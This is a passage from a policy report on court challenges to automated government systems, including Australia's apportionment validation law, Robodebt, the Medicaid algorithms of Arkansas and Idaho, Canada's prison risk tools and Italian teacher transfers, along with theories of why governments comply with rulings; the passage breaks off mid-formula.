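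The department estimates that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people and about $2.9 billion of debt between September 2003 and December 2020. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that about 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and held by around 3 million people, were potentially affected. Its estimate seems to include earlier years, and nobody has checked the debts individually. People had already repaid about 97% of them, and the average debt was 19 years old.

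In samples, about 63% of debts involving wages relied on the method. A senior official told the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee that in 35 to 40% of sampled cases the person would have owed slightly more without it. Recalculating the affected debts by the date of payment lowered their total value by about 7%. The typical error was therefore modest, but some people may have lost much more, and Centrelink had no lawful basis for the original sums.

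### What the 2025 Act validated

The government considered either waiving or recalculating every potentially affected debt. It rejected recalculation because thousands of officials would have had to work for years on old files, and people would have faced new uncertainty about debts they had paid long before. It said a general waiver would be unfair to people who had to repay other debts.

The Ombudsman had suggested that a large-scale waiver might be the fairest option if individual reviews would take years. Anderson (2025), in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, answers that it may be fair to treat people differently when the agency calculated their debts unlawfully. Anderson's is the better argument on fairness, though it doesn't address how to repay people whose records no longer exist.

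The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) took effect on 5 December 2025. Under it, a past decision is valid, and always was, if apportionment was the only thing wrong with it. The Act covers wages earned between July 1991 and 6 December 2020. It excludes Robodebt, a separate scheme that averaged people's yearly income. When officials make a new decision about the old period, they must work through these steps:

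1. If they can tell in which fortnight the person earned the money, they count it there.
2. If they can't, but they know the pay period, they use apportionment.
3. If they know neither, they count the money when the person received it.

Matthew Chaplin's case shows how much the second step matters. He was a student with a casual job at a grocery store who reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. In 2019, a match against tax records exposed the difference, and Centrelink demanded $911.98. His payslips did not list the days he had worked, and his former employer had no record of them. The department replaced apportionment with a "receipt method", which counted wages when he was paid, and the debt fell to $806.16 (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026, *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*). Chaplin argued that if officials could not show when he had earned the money,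 they could not show that he owed anything.

A majority of the Full Federal Court ruled against Chaplin in July 2025. Justice Kennett dissented, partly because the receipt method makes the legal test depend on which documents survive. The government introduced its bill in September. In November the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal, and both Houses passed the bill 20 days later, while the appeal was pending.

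On 17 June 2026, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*, the High Court of Australia unanimously accepted the receipt method under the old law. The department therefore had a lawful way to recalculate debts like Chaplin's without retroactive validation. For new decisions, however, the Act puts apportionment ahead of the receipt method. Because Chaplin's payslips show the pay period, officials assessing his wages afresh would apparently have to use apportionment, the method the government had conceded was unlawful.

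### The compensation and the people it leaves out

The Act also created a compensation scheme, with applications open until 29 January 2027. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, a person with a debt below $200 receives the full amount. People with larger debts receive $200, $400 or $600, with the maximum for debts of $5,000 or more.

Rudge and O'Donovan call these payments inadequate for most debts because they are based on averages, not on what each person lost. That is doubtful if the loss is the difference between the amounts the two methods produce. The median affected debt was $330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, so a typical person would get $200 for an error of perhaps $20 or $30. The difference in Chaplin's case was about $106. The criticism is stronger for large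 debts, and also if one thinks the state should return all the money it had no legal right to collect.

The scheme's larger weakness may be that people must apply. Over half of the potentially affected debts belong to people who no longer receive benefits. In *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Chaplin, calls on the government to contact these people. It also wants a six-year limit on pursuing debts, as does Legal Aid NSW in its *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026). Parliament removed the old limit in 2016, so Centrelink can still ask people for money long after they have thrown away their payslips.

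The Act does not deal with criminal convictions. Federal prosecutors identified 159 people, prosecuted between May 2018 and May 2023, whose debts involved apportionment. Two were in custody in November 2023. Some of the 159 may have committed the offence anyway, but a court may have convicted or sentenced them on the wrong amount. Rudge and O'Donovan worry that people who accept compensation might also lose the right to a criminal appeal, because they must release the Commonwealth from all claims. The release probably doesn't go that far, since it concerns claims against the Commonwealth, and the government describes the effect as immunity from civil liability.

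Validation may also become routine. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* describes a later bill as the latest in a series of responses to agencies' unlawful decisions, with apportionment the most significant example.

### Immunity for the telephone companies

The US Congress intervened earlier, before any court had decided whether the conduct was lawful. In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had let the National Security Agency (NSA) monitor some Americans' international communications without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a special court's approval for such surveillance. It also let victims of unlawful surveillance claim at least $1,000 each in damages, which could have added up to billions of dollars for a company with millions of customers.

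The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in January 2006. The case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, relied on a retired technician, Mark Klein, who described a secure room in San Francisco that received copies of internet traffic. The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it would expose state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused that July, and also held that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged dragnet surveillance was legal. AT&T and the government appealed.

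The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 ended this case and dozens like it. It requires a court to dismiss a suit against a company if the Attorney General certifies one of several things, for example that the company gave no help, or that it acted on a written request stating that the President had authorised the programme and that officials had found it lawful. The judge can reject the certificate only if it isn't supported by substantial evidence, and can examine that evidence in secret. The company doesn't have to show that the surveillance was in fact lawful.

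Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had trusted official assurances after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could not defend themselves with classified evidence, and might refuse to help in a future emergency. Opponents, led by Senators Russ Feingold and Chris Dodd, replied that Congress had made companies liable so that they would refuse unlawful requests. Senator Arlen Specter proposed letting the suits go ahead with the government as defendant. The Senate rejected his proposal, which would have met the companies' main complaints while still letting a court rule on the programme.

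Walker dismissed the suits in June 2009. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011, rejecting the argument that Congress had given its lawmaking power to the Attorney General. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

The Act left people free to sue the government, but that route also failed. In 2010 Walker ruled that the NSA programme had unlawfully targeted an Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, and two of its lawyers, and he awarded the lawyers about $20,000 each. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award in 2012 because the 1978 Act did not allow damages claims against the government itself. Since the companies were immune too, people the programme had targeted had a legal right to damages but almost nobody to collect them from. Congress could give the same kind of immunity to other industries, including AI developers.

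### A ruling that Congress followed

Congress responded differently to *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The records showed numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed it to obtain things "relevant" to an authorised investigation. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because investigators might find something in it later.

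The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this reading on 7 May 2015. The judges held that Congress had not authorised collection on this scale, so they didn't decide whether the collection was also unconstitutional. They refused to order an immediate halt because section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating it.

Congress could have authorised the programme with a sentence in a new Act, but on 2 June it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after six months. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask the special court for those connected with a specific number or similar search term. The agency could also get the records of people in contact with that number, and of the people in contact with them. This still produced hundreds of millions of records a year. The NSA stopped using the new power in 2019, after technical problems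 gave it records it had no right to hold, and the power expired in March 2020.

The ruling probably mattered less to this outcome than the timing did. The public already knew about the programme, and the law would lapse unless both Houses passed a bill. A federal oversight board had reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to stopping a threat to the United States. In 2008, by contrast, supporters of immunity could say that they were protecting a counterterrorism programme and the companies that had done as the President asked.

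### Rewording the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

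SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision about her. On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain how its software worked, and the lender might not know.

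The same rule applies to public bodies. If caseworkers nearly always follow a fraud score, an agency can't escape Article 22 just by having one of them sign the letter. Under the ruling, a legislature can still authorise such scores in a statute with safeguards.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which purely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to face them. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission says the present wording leaves companies unsure whether they must use staff whenever staff could do the job. Privacy campaigners object that a business could then call almost any automation necessary, and that people would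 lose a clearly stated right.

The proposal would leave the SCHUFA ruling's interpretation of "decision" in place, so a score on which a lender relies heavily would still count as one. Lenders would gain most, because they could use the contract exception more easily. A welfare agency usually has no contract with claimants, so it would still need a law with safeguards. In early 2026 the proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council, which must both adopt it before it can take effect.

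Britain has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person reconsider it if they ask. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. Police can postpone the safeguards in some cases, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

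The government argued that the old rule discouraged useful automation and confused organisations about what they could do. Critics such as the Public Law Project, a legal charity, replied that people would now have to notice a bad decision and challenge it, whereas previously the organisation had to justify automating it. That burden falls heavily on people who don't understand the notice or can't wait for a review. The change is smaller than it sounds for benefits, because British law has let computers make social security decisions since 1998. The Act was not a reply to the SCHUFA ruling, since the previous government had proposed much the same change in 2022 and new EU Court rulings no longer bind British judges.

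### What limits these laws

A legislature that changes the law retroactively may face protections that an ordinary statute can't remove. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal Parliament acquires property, and a claim for the return of money can count as property. This is probably why the 2025 Act preserves claims based on "general law" rights, which judges developed without a statute. The Department of Social Services' *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment* confirms that people can still bring such claims unless they accept compensation. Few people will sue on their own over $330, so the protection is most useful in a class action, but anyone who accepts a payment can no longer be part of one.

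American law protects a final judgment more strongly than a pending claim. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order courts to reopen cases they have finally decided. The customers in *Hepting* had won only a preliminary ruling, so Congress could still change the law that governed their case.

In Europe the right to a fair trial can protect people with pending cases from retroactive laws. In February 2013 the English Court of Appeal quashed regulations under which jobseekers had lost benefits for refusing unpaid work placements. Within weeks Parliament passed an Act validating the penalties, partly to avoid repaying up to £130 million. In 2014 the High Court declared the Act incompatible with the right to a fair trial because the state had changed the law to win cases already before the courts. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2016, but only for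 people who had already appealed against their penalties. Ministers corrected the law for that group in 2020, but everyone else's penalties remained in place.

Chaplin had no equivalent protection, since Australia has no national bill of rights. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Report 7 of 2025* (2025) found that validation may limit the rights to social security and to an effective remedy. The committee can only advise, and its report came out on the day the bill passed.

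The EU can amend its data protection regulation, but its Charter also protects personal data, and the EU Court could annul the amendment as it annulled the data retention directive. Britain faces a commercial constraint, because personal data flow freely from the EU only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after examining the new Act, so a legislature can evidently weaken this right a good deal before it loses the free flow of data.

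Politics sometimes limits these laws more than the courts do. In February 2008, the US House of Representatives let a temporary surveillance law lapse rather than accept immunity for telephone companies, though it agreed to a revised version that summer. Australia's government attached compensation to its validation law and did not include Robodebt, although Parliament could have tried to validate that too.

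## Benefit, staffing and risk-scoring systems: which ended and which came back

Australia's Parliament left Robodebt out of its 2025 validation law, but the government had stopped using Robodebt's method six years earlier. Agencies run most benefit and prison software under general powers, so they can usually end or rebuild a program without a legislature's approval. After losing a case, an agency may rewrite its letters, readopt the old rule after proper consultation, or hire another contractor. Any of these can satisfy a judge and still leave claimants in roughly the same position.

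### Polish job-centre profiling

From 2014 every Polish job centre had to sort unemployed people with a computerised questionnaire. The Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people* describes 24 questions that measured how far someone was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter it. The answers put each person into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, supposedly the hardest to find work for, could get little of the training or subsidised work open to others.

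Officials kept the scoring confidential. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, the questions became public only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, intervened, and the scoring rules followed after a court judgment. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, the national ombudsman, objected in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* that the law let officials use personal data without proper guarantees.

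The Constitutional Tribunal largely agreed on 6 June 2018. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), five judges unanimously struck down the provision that let the labour minister set the profiling rules by regulation, because Poland's constitution requires a statute to govern how the state collects people's data. They kept the provision in force for another 12 months. They did not find the lack of a separate appeal against a profile unconstitutional.

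This was a legality ruling, so Parliament could have answered it by moving the questions and the scoring into the Act, but it abolished profiling in 2019 instead. GISWatch fairly calls the episode a successful human rights intervention, but falling unemployment also helped. The registered rate fell from about 13% in the spring of 2014 to under 6% five years later, so job centres had less need to ration help. As with SyRI in the Netherlands, the government could have repaired its system but decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

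### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt is the nickname for the system Centrelink used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. The software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings people had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why or produce old payslips, the software spread the income the employer had reported evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight. Income apportionment spread only the income from a single payslip.

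Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing. The table uses the simplified rule from the apportionment example, which cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight.

| Fortnights on benefit | Earnings per fortnight | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
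|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| What averaging assumed | $1,000 | $250 | $3,250 |

Centrelink would have told her that she owed $4,550, and could have added a 10% penalty of $455, when she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular.

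Robodebt also shifted the work of proving a debt from Centrelink staff to claimants. Staff had previously asked employers for payslips when the records disagreed, but under the scheme claimants had to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

### The lawsuits, the refunds and the Royal Commission

Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, points out that legal experts had explained what was wrong with the method three years before the government gave in. Carney had also ruled against such debts as a member of the tribunal that reviewed Centrelink's decisions. The tribunal didn't publish those rulings and the government didn't appeal them, so the scheme carried on. Early in 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, and Centrelink wiped her debt before a judge could rule.

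Its next client was Deanna Amato, a council worker whose tax refund the government had taken to pay off a debt. Her hearing was due in early December 2019. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The following Monday it sent the court a letter conceding parts of her case (*Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, The Canberra Times). Two days later the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders recorded that officials had no proper basis for deciding that she owed money, so their conclusion was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense" (*Court finds robodebt unlawful*, Information Age, 2019). The government also accepted that the penalty was unlawful.

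The judge therefore had to decide very little, and the orders covered only Amato. The test cases mattered far more than the judgment, because they forced ministers, who might not otherwise have asked, to get formal advice on a method the government would have to defend in public. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior courtroom lawyer, had advised that the method was unlawful.

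The prospect of paying damages did more to get people their money back. Six people brought a class action in November 2019 on behalf of everyone affected. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth $721 million, and that November it settled the class action just before the trial. The group included about 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The $112 million settlement covered interest and legal costs, and the government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts. Only certain categories of people received a share, so the judge had to examine whether the deal was fair to the others, according to Level Twenty Seven Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

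When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he called Robodebt a shameful chapter but thought it was more likely a blunder than a conspiracy. He did not have the documents that emerged later. Labor won the 2022 election after promising a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. Victims used the new evidence to reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

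Politics probably decided how generously the government put things right. Apportionment affected more debts than Robodebt, yet Parliament made it lawful retroactively. By 2025 no government could have done that for Robodebt, because families had described in televised hearings the suicides that followed debt notices. The lawsuits ended the averaging, but Centrelink still checks earnings against other data. Since 2020 it has received payroll figures directly from employers, so it has much less need to guess.

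### Arkansas readopts its algorithm, then replaces it

Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home so that disabled people can stay out of institutions. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups, that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours.

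Almost half of those on the programme lost hours. The people who sued had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the state Supreme Court's 2017 ruling. A cut of that size would take 24 hours from someone receiving 56. Claimants described going without food and lying in soiled clothes. The official in charge and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants.

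Appeals inside the department rarely succeeded. According to a lawmaker quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, nine of 281 appeals succeeded in two years. A disability rights lawyer said people could win only by showing that the letter announcing the cut was inadequate or that a nurse had recorded an answer wrongly, not by showing that their hours were too few.

Claimants won in court on two points about notice. In November 2016 a federal judge ordered the department to explain in plain terms why it was cutting a person's hours. The other case concerned notice to the public. State law requires an agency to announce a new rule and invite comments, and the department's 2015 announcement had not mentioned the algorithm. A county judge, Wendell Griffen, blocked the cuts for the people who had sued, and the state Supreme Court upheld his order in 2017.

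On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm at all until it had properly adopted a rule. What followed took less than a year:

1. Within days the department adopted an emergency rule, which needs no public notice, and a panel of legislators approved it. The department argued that the ban itself had caused the emergency by leaving it unable to assess anyone.
2. The next week Griffen held the department in contempt. He later suspended the emergency rule too.
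3. The department took public comments, held five hearings around the state and adopted a permanent rule.
4. On 8 October Griffen lifted the ban. Almost 2,400 applications had piled up, and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment.
5. In December the panel approved rules for a different method, which the department began using in January 2019.

In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, the Democrat-Gazette reported. The majority reasoned that the department had adopted a rule, as Griffen had told it to do. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting, thought the department had sidestepped the order "by running to the legislature". He noted that it had not shown it ever asked federal officials whether it could use another method. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, had suggested going back to nurses.

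Both readings are defensible, but the majority's follows from the reason the claimants had won, which was that the public had no chance to comment. Once the public has commented, such a ruling can't protect anyone's hours, as Griffen's decision to lift the ban in October shows. The department then chose to drop the algorithm, though two years of lawsuits and bad publicity must have made that choice easier.

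### What the replacement did

Under the new method, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, a nurse employed by the contractor Optum visits and asks set questions, and an algorithm uses the answers to decide whether the person qualifies. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a history of the litigation by the claimants' lawyers, calls the new method less complex than the old system. But the assessment found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Comparing the two systems by average hours would leave these people out, because they no longer had any hours.

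Legal help mattered a great deal. De Liban (2019), in *ARChoices Update*, reported more than 85 calls in nine months, most from people facing termination. Legal Aid had largely been able to get them new assessments, which qualified them for care. He complained that the department did not consistently count the people it cut off or whose hours it reduced, and he suspected that many people with too few hours never appealed.

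Federal rules let people keep their care while they appeal, if they appeal in time. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, three people who had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week appealed promptly but still went without care for two to three months. The department admitted this was a mistake, while the claimants alleged that its computers made such cuts automatically. The court let them sue officials personally, which is unusual because immunity rules normally prevent people from recovering money for lost Medicaid care.

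Arkansas settled in 2023 for $460,000, with $120,000 going to each claimant, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). For everyone else, the more useful term is that care now continues automatically during a timely appeal unless the person opts out. The department also has to rewrite its notices and report the number of appeals to Legal Aid. These rules make a wrong decision less harmful, but they don't change the algorithm that makes it.

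The department still uses the Independent Assessment for this programme. In November 2025, however, it proposed dropping the tool for a separate personal care service and having nurses do the assessments instead, according to its *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025). It expected the whole package of changes to save about $6.2 million a year. Cost and simplicity seem to have prompted the proposal to drop the tool for personal care, while the lawsuits never ended its use in home care.

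### Idaho's blocked cuts

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for the support of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. Its budget tool started every person at a fixed sum and adjusted it according to an assessor's answers. One claimant, K.C., started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before other adjustments. She could spend no more than the final figure on her care.

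When the state cut budgets in July 2011, by as much as 40% for some people, it called the formula a trade secret. Claimants sued in January 2012, and Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts because the letters did not explain them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho examined the tool itself:

- The state had started with 3,512 people's records to build it, but so many contained errors or gaps that the statistical software could use only 733.
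- Its own officials estimated that the tool would give 10% to 15% of people too little.
- When staff had reviewed budgets by hand, they had raised 62% of those they looked at. The state had since abolished that review.
- It had never checked how many people received too little, and it had stopped plans for testing on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

Winmill held that a tool this unreliable took people's benefits arbitrarily, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to improve the tool with the claimants' lawyers, test it regularly, and find a competent helper for anyone who wanted to appeal, but he did not ban formulas. The court approved the parties' settlement in January 2017, with the aim of having a new tool in place within two years.

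Idaho still had no new tool in late 2025. It had chosen one called the Supports Intensity Scale, but its publisher refused to let claimants see the user's manual. Winmill ruled in 2023 that the state couldn't set budgets with a secret manual, and the publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In his order of March 2025 in the same case, Winmill accepted that nobody had foreseen the problem. He was perhaps too kind. In 2016 he had dealt with nearly the same objection from the publisher of the old assessment, so both sides had good reason to ask about the manual before choosing. (The claimants' lawyers had sat on the working group that reviewed it.)

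Winmill nonetheless held the state in civil contempt, because it had delayed the new tool on its own initiative and missed a June 2022 deadline without asking for more time. As a penalty, the state had to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. A special master, an expert whom Winmill appointed to speed up the process, is now helping the two sides find another tool. Winmill admitted that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of a state department.

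The ruling has failed for a decade to produce a new system, but it is the most successful benefit case here in terms of money. The injunction restored about $30 million a year for a class of about 4,000 people, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. That averages $7,500 each per year, though some lost nothing in 2011 and others lost much more. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that the state must still keep each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011 until the replacement is ready. Delay therefore costs the state money and protects the claimants, the reverse of its effect under a suspended declaration of invalidity.

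Idaho's legislature has cut spending without touching those budgets, by lowering the rates it pays care providers. It had raised the rates in 2022, partly to support the new tool. In 2026 it cut them by $21.8 million a year, and some lawmakers argued that the tool had never arrived. Together with an earlier cut, this takes 10% off providers' rates, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Supporters say the rates are still 33% higher than four years ago. One provider warned that any further cut would probably close her business, and people who can't find staff get little use from a protected budget.

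### Canada's prison risk tools

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess whether prisoners were psychopathic or likely to reoffend. The results can affect a prisoner's security level and chances of release. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and nobody had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

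In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert by seven votes to two, but on narrower grounds than he wanted. It rejected his claims that his Charter rights to liberty and equality had been violated. It declared that the prison service had breached its duty, under an ordinary statute, to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The court did not find that the risk-assessment tools were biased, only that the service had known of the concern for years and had not looked into it.

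The remedy let the service either research the tools or stop using them. Its record gave little reason to expect it to act quickly. The Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada* describes how the service promised to get an outside opinion but never did. In 2005 the service promised a review. Judges relied on that review to dismiss Ewert's case in 2007, but the service never finished it.

Since the ruling, the service has worked with university researchers on assessments of Indigenous prisoners that take account of their circumstances, but it appears not to have put new tools into general use. The declaration did not cover the Custody Rating Scale, a separate questionnaire that helps to set a prisoner's security level on arrival. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that the service was placing Indigenous and Black prisoners in higher-security prisons at twice the rate of others, and criticised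 it for not dealing with doubts about the scale.

Indigenous women have tried to bring a class action over how the service rates their risk. The Federal Court refused to certify it in January 2023. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that refusal but let the lead claimant rewrite her claim (Schofield 2025, *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*). Seven years after Ewert won, other prisoners were still arguing about how to get a similar complaint heard. An order to stop using the tools by a set date would have given the service a reason to hurry. A declaration based on a duty to take "reasonable steps" lets the service argue that research in progress is itself a reasonable step.

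### Italian teachers and the rules that spread

In 2016 Italy's education ministry used a computer program to transfer teachers around the country. Many complained that it sent them far from home for no reason they could understand. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), a legal journal, published a ruling from Bari on a teacher who called her transfer unexplained and illogical, so courts were still handling disputes over the transfers long afterwards.

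Italian judges disagreed about whether a public body could use software to make decisions at all. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it in principle, as long as people could learn the rule the software applied and judges could review it. The Lazio regional court was stricter in May 2019. It held that, without stated reasons, neither the teacher nor a judge could follow how the ministry had reached its decision, and that this weakened the constitutional right to go to court.

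The more permissive view prevailed in *Sentenza 8472/2019* (2019), in which the Council of State dealt with teachers who objected to an undisclosed algorithm that had not worked properly. The court set conditions for any such system: people must be able to find out that a body uses an algorithm and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and the system must not discriminate. The ministry's inability to show how the software had allocated the posts was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

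These conditions became statute in 2023, when Article 30 of the new public contracts code required automated decisions in procurement to meet all three, in nearly the same words. The route from ruling to statute was unusually direct because the government had asked the Council of State to draft the code. Italy's 2025 artificial intelligence law extended much of this approach to public bodies generally. They must let people know how an AI system works, and a human remains responsible for the decision. But a simple ranking program like the one that moved the teachers may not count as AI. If it doesn't, the court's rulings still protect teachers better than the law does.

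Teachers gained a right to understand and contest their postings, but automated postings continued. The ministry has since used software to fill temporary teaching posts as well, and teachers have kept suing over the results.

### The cases side by side

Times run from the main ruling, up to December 2026 where the matter is still open.

| System | Ground | Remedy | Outcome | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
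| Polish job-centre profiling | Minister, not Parliament, set the rules | Provision lapsed after 12 months | Ended | 1 year |
| Robodebt | No basis for concluding that a debt existed | Orders by consent, then settlements | Averaging ended; data checks continue | Averaging stopped 8 days before the orders |
| Arkansas, 2016 algorithm | No proper public notice of the rule | Ban until properly adopted | Re-authorised much as before, then replaced | 5 months |
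| Arkansas, replacement | Care cut during appeals | Settlement with $460,000 | Continued under tighter rules on appeals | 7 months after the appeal ruling |
| Idaho budget tool | Unreliable and unexplained | Injunction and settlement | Cuts blocked; replacement not built | Over 10 years, still open |
| Canadian prison tools | Accuracy for Indigenous prisoners not checked | Declaration | Research, but apparently no general replacement | Over 8 years, still open |
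| Italian teacher transfers | Nobody could follow how it worked | Procedure held unlawful | Software allowed on conditions, later in legislation | 4 years |

The table makes lawsuits look more effective than they usually are, because people write about famous wins. Masterton's case nearly disappeared from public view when Centrelink cancelled her debt, and Carney's tribunal rulings went unpublished. The lawmaker's figures imply 272 failed appeals in Arkansas, but these are known only as a total. Claims that fail early get even less attention. In August 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of a suit by a Nebraska woman who said the state had ended her Medicaid without proper notice. It held that state immunity barred her claim, although it had let the Arkansas claimants go ahead less than three years earlier.

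## What makes governments obey rulings

The judge in Idaho could stop the state from cutting disabled people's budgets, but he had to rely on the state to build a better budget tool, and ten years later it still hadn't. Most courts that rule against an automated state system likewise depend on the losing government to fix it. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that judges have "neither Force nor Will but merely judgment". Even so, the share of constitutions that let courts review laws rose from under 20% in 1900 to about 80% by the end of the century, according to *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson, 2025).

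### Why anyone obeys a court

Some rulings need little help from politicians. In *Constraining the Court*, a study of Canadian Charter rulings, Kelly (2024) uses the American political scientist Matthew Hall's distinction between rulings that lower courts carry out themselves, by applying them in later cases, and rulings that need a legislature or a ministry to act. A tribunal can cancel a welfare debt itself because averaging cannot prove it, but deleting fingerprints from a police database depends on willing officials, who often work for the body that lost the case.

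Driscoll and colleagues describe two political penalties that can make a government obey a ruling that needs help to be enforced. Other politicians can impose the first. Parties that expect to lose office some day have a reason to accept limits now so that their rivals will accept them later, and a government that breaks the rules may find that nobody trusts its promises. Voters can impose the second by withdrawing their support.

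Driscoll and colleagues call a court effective if it can bring about such penalties, and they warn against judging effectiveness by obedience alone. A government may obey because it has lost interest in the policy. Poland's government, for example, had probably lost interest in profiling the unemployed once unemployment fell. A government may also disobey because it misjudged how angry people would be.

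### Vanberg's model

The political scientist Georg Vanberg wrote the best-known account of how voters punish governments that disobey courts. He studied Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, one of the most respected in the world, and found that politicians evade even its rulings.

In 1992 the court struck down a subsidy that gave every party with at least 2% of the vote a fixed sum. In 1994 parliament introduced a payment of one mark per vote, plus 30 pfennigs for each of a party's first five million votes. Vanberg points out in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* that the extra payment worked much like the old fixed sum, since every party with at least five million votes received the same 1.5 million marks. Fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for the bill and the federal president hesitated before signing it, but the subject was dull, the established parties all benefited,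 and it became law.

Vanberg argues that legislators weigh what they would gain by evading a ruling against the risk of a public backlash. In a simplified form, a government evades if

b > p × c

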